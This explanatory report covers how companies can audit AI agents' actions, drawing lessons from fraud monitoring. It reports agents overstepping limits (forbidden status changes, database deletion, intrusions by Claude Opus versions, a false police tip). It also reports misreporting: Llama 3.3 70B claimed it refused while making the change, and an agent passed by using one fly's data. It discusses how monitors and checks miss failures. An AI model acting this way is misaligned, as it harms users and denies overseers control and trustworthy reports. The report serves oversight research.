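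Good logs don't have to slow an agent down much. The researchers tested Aegis, a tool that checks each action before it happens and records the result. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain, and a digital signature lets outsiders verify the log. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, a small fraction of the 250 milliseconds Ant International has for a payment. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But it only partly met the fourth condition, because it didn't record the whole chain of agents behind an action.

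Nian and colleagues built the tools they tested, and they haven't yet audited a working system from start to finish. Their framework also covers only rules that software can check, such as a required approval, and not questions that often take judgment, such as whether an email reveals too much about a customer. They don't think audits can replace blocking dangerous actions. They want companies to do both, partly because a company may later need to explain an action it allowed.

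### The case against relying on audits

An audit can explain a mistake but often can't reverse it. If an agent deletes a database and its backups in nine seconds, a perfect log may help the company prevent the next deletion, but it won't restore the data. Nor will it make the private information in the email private again.

Reviewers may also fail to recognize a mistake when they look at it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyze how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average the results across the group. Its answers were within the allowed margin, so it passed. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it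 had used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group average.

The lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs normally and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

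Fraud investigators have an easier job than the team in the fly experiment did, because they can ask the cardholder. The team had no equivalent person to ask and needed an expert to work through the method.

Reading the log also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east, exchanging 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read them. The reviewer could read only 16 such logs in an eight-hour day, while the fraud team in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests could check 100 cards a day. Asking the agent to explain itself isn't a reliable shortcut, because its explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

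The fly example also supports auditing, because a careful review exposed the shortcut. Passi and Singh consider such reviews necessary, but they object to making users responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the time, information and authority to do it. Their examples come from one laboratory and don't show how often reviewers miss errors.

### Spotting failures before they do harm

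An audit could prevent some harm if it began while the agent was still working. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding problems before, during and after a run, which is one attempt by an agent at a task. Before the run, the methods looked for permissions the agent didn't need. During the run, they tried to predict failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, or from all of them. Afterwards, they had to detect failed runs or find the step that caused the failure.

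| When | Task | Score of a trivial method | Scores of the methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Find unneeded permissions in 1,187 configurations | 0.601 | 0.020 to 0.695 |
| During | Predict failure in 376 coding runs | 0.483 | 0.534 to 0.818 |
| During | Predict failure in 660 customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.541 to 0.645 |
| After | Detect failure in the same coding runs | 0.483 | 0.319 to 0.850 |
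| After | Detect failure in the same customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.490 to 0.665 |
| After | Find the decisive step in 126 failed runs | 0.119 | 0.048 to 0.452 |

The score for permissions combines precision with the share of unneeded permissions found. The trivial method flags every permission. For predicting and detecting failure, the score is the chance that a method rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The "during" scores are averages over the four stages. The last row is the share of runs in which a method picked the right step.

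After a quarter of the steps in the coding runs, a method that looked at how the steps depended on each other scored 0.742, which seems to offer early warning. A flexible model that used only the size of the run so far did about as well, because failed coding runs tended to be shorter. The first quarter of a short run is also short, so its size indicates the run's final length. A live monitor might not be able to match these scores, because there is no way to tell during a run when a quarter of the steps have passed.

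In the customer-service runs, no method reached the researchers' warning threshold of 0.70 at any stage. Even the full record barely helped, so waiting until the end of the run wouldn't solve the problem.

Finding the decisive step was also hard. GPT-5.5 did best, finding it in 45% of the failed runs. In a separate test, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. An auditor who relied on these models to explain a known failure would get the wrong step about half the time.

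Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to audit unfinished runs. After each step, using only the record so far, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. They collected about 2,300 runs on math, coding and more open-ended tasks. They planted errors in some successful runs and had several AI judges locate the errors in runs that had failed naturally. They first trained the model on pairs of records that differed only by the decisive step, then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

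On runs held back for testing, the model scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of decisive steps found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 46.6. The new model did best on coding (79) and math (77), but scored only 49 on the open-ended tasks, which are probably closest to office work.

It identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of good ones. If 1% of a company's 10,000 runs fail, it would raise about 60 correct alarms and 238 false ones. Four false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if each takes little time to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms in 43.2% of good runs, so it would interrupt about 4,280 of them.

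Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on outside data, where it identified the decisive step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. The two percentages may cover different runs. They fit 15 correct answers out of 26 and 16 out of 42, possibly because each counts only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of decisive steps, and the new model scored higher because it made fewer wrong guesses.

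Even a perfect auditor of this kind checks each step after the agent has taken it. It can stop the agent from relying on a wrong search result, but it can't stop a step from deleting a database. Preventing that requires a check before the step runs, like the one in Aegis.

### How many runs an audit must cover

An agent can do a task correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because language models generate text partly at random. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how much this matters by giving nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, for 2,128 runs in total. The software restored the same database before each run, then compared the database with the original afterwards and counted any change outside the task as damage.

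The agent's main task was to reopen an incident report and move a change request forward. The change needed approval from a review board, and the database contained none, so the agent should have reopened the report and stopped. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column is based on the assumption that the observed rate of damage is the true rate.

| Model | Runs with damage | 95% range for the true rate | Chance that eight runs show no damage |
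|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 21% to 56% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 7% to 52% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 5% to 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 3.5% to 29% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% | 60% |

Each model had only eight runs on most of the other tasks. If none of the eight caused damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 37%.

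None of the models caused damage in every run of any task, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a model is safe. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development of the test, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. For the three models Khurdi set aside to confirm the results, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from five combinations, fewer than the eight Khurdi had required in advance.

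If the true rate of damage with Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 in 32, an auditor would need 18 runs of the main task for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. At the ends of the range in the table, the auditor would need 8 or about 55 runs.

Some of the damage was mild. In 18 of the 20 cases from the three confirmation models, the agent edited something like the unapproved change's description or a work note, without advancing the change itself. Claude Opus 4.6's results are more worrying because it changed the status of the request awaiting approval in at least four of its five damaging runs.

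The test system's checks counted those 18 cases as successes because they covered only whether the agent had reopened the report and left the change request's status unchanged. An audit of the agents' messages could also have been misleading, since Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused. Auditors therefore need to compare the system before and after the agent's work, as well as read the log.

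Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage in some runs and not others, so the rates don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The study is also a stronger argument against approving an agent based on a few tests than against auditing its real work. A company that compares the database after every real run doesn't have to guess whether the next run will resemble the last. But it still discovers the damage afterwards, which is why Khurdi recommends checking every run before the agent commits a change.

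### Which lessons from fraud carry over

Comparing cohorts at the same age and checking decisions at random work for agents too. Random checks matter more for agents, because people may never report most of an agent's errors. For the same reason, a company can't assume, as fraud teams do, that a decision was correct because nobody reported a problem.

Limits on exposure, as used in fraud monitoring, apply only partly to agents. A company can cap the total value of unreviewed purchases, but the harm from a leaked medical record is hard to measure in money. After-the-fact audits can be enough for actions that the company can reverse, or whose total losses it can bear until the audit. The company should check irreversible actions, such as deletions and messages to outsiders, before the agent takes them.

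Agent errors may be less independent than the usual calculations assume. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a task that goes wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. Khurdi measured a correlation of 0.212 between runs of the same task by the same model, where 0 means the runs are independent and 1 means they all turn out alike. A company might check 30 runs of each of 100 kinds of task and find no errors. If errors were independent, these 3,000 checks would rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. With a correlation of 0.212, they would rule out only a rate of about 0.35% or more, according to a standard model for grouped data. Checking more kinds of task, with fewer runs of each, would give a better estimate of the overall rate. Fraud errors also cluster, because a gang that finds a weakness keeps using it, so the difference between agent errors and fraud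 errors is one of degree.

Labels from an old agent are also hard to use for testing its replacement. A fraud team can test a new model on old payments because whether a payment was fraudulent doesn't depend on which model scored it. But an agent's label describes what that agent did, and a new model might have acted differently. The company can find out what would have happened then only by repeating the task in a copy of the system, as Khurdi did.

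Some models already have successors when their errors are discovered. Anthropic was already testing Opus 4.7 when it discovered the January 2026 intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Zhao and colleagues included Claude Opus 5 in their separate test later that year. But an old model can stay in use after a new one is released. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Anthropic was still running it on 18 July 2026, when the model sent the false tip to the police. Those nine months are about twice the 135 days it took for 99% of Ant International's fraud labels to arrive.

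A company should therefore record the model version with every action and start a new cohort when the version changes. Deng's allowance for gradual changes in risk wouldn't cover a sudden switch to a different model, so the new one needs its own audits before it can work with as little supervision as the old one.

### How long to keep the logs

These audits are impossible if the company has deleted the logs. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that use high-risk AI systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's online guide, *Article 26*. The legal text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which may be longer. The requirement covers only logs that the company controls, and other laws can change the minimum. Providers of high-risk systems have the same minimum, according to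 the text published by activeMind.legal, but those that are financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes them apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many agents won't be high-risk systems under the Act.

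The table shows whether a company that deleted every log after exactly six months would still have the evidence it needed.

| Case | Delay | Would the log still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Longest silent failure in Wu's study | 60 days | Yes |
| Intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 16 weeks | Yes |
| 99% of Ant International's fraud labels | 135 days | Yes |
| Visa dispute that goes to arbitration | Up to 190 days | Not at the last deadline |
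| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 months | Probably not |
| Conversations that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifier missed | Up to about 11 months | Not for the oldest ones |
| Visa dispute over undelivered goods | Up to 540 days | Not for the slowest ones |

Keeping logs for six months is long enough for most card fraud, but not for the slowest disputes or some agent errors. For payments, a company can keep its logs until the card networks' deadlines have passed, plus some time to investigate. Agent errors have no such deadline, so the company should review a random sample of each month's runs before deleting the logs, and keep the full record of any run it still has doubts about.

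Storing logs for longer also means holding more personal data, and the agent's supplier may hold some of the logs. Passi and Singh advise companies to adopt an agent only if the supplier agrees to log access, retention periods and the right to an independent assessment, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong.
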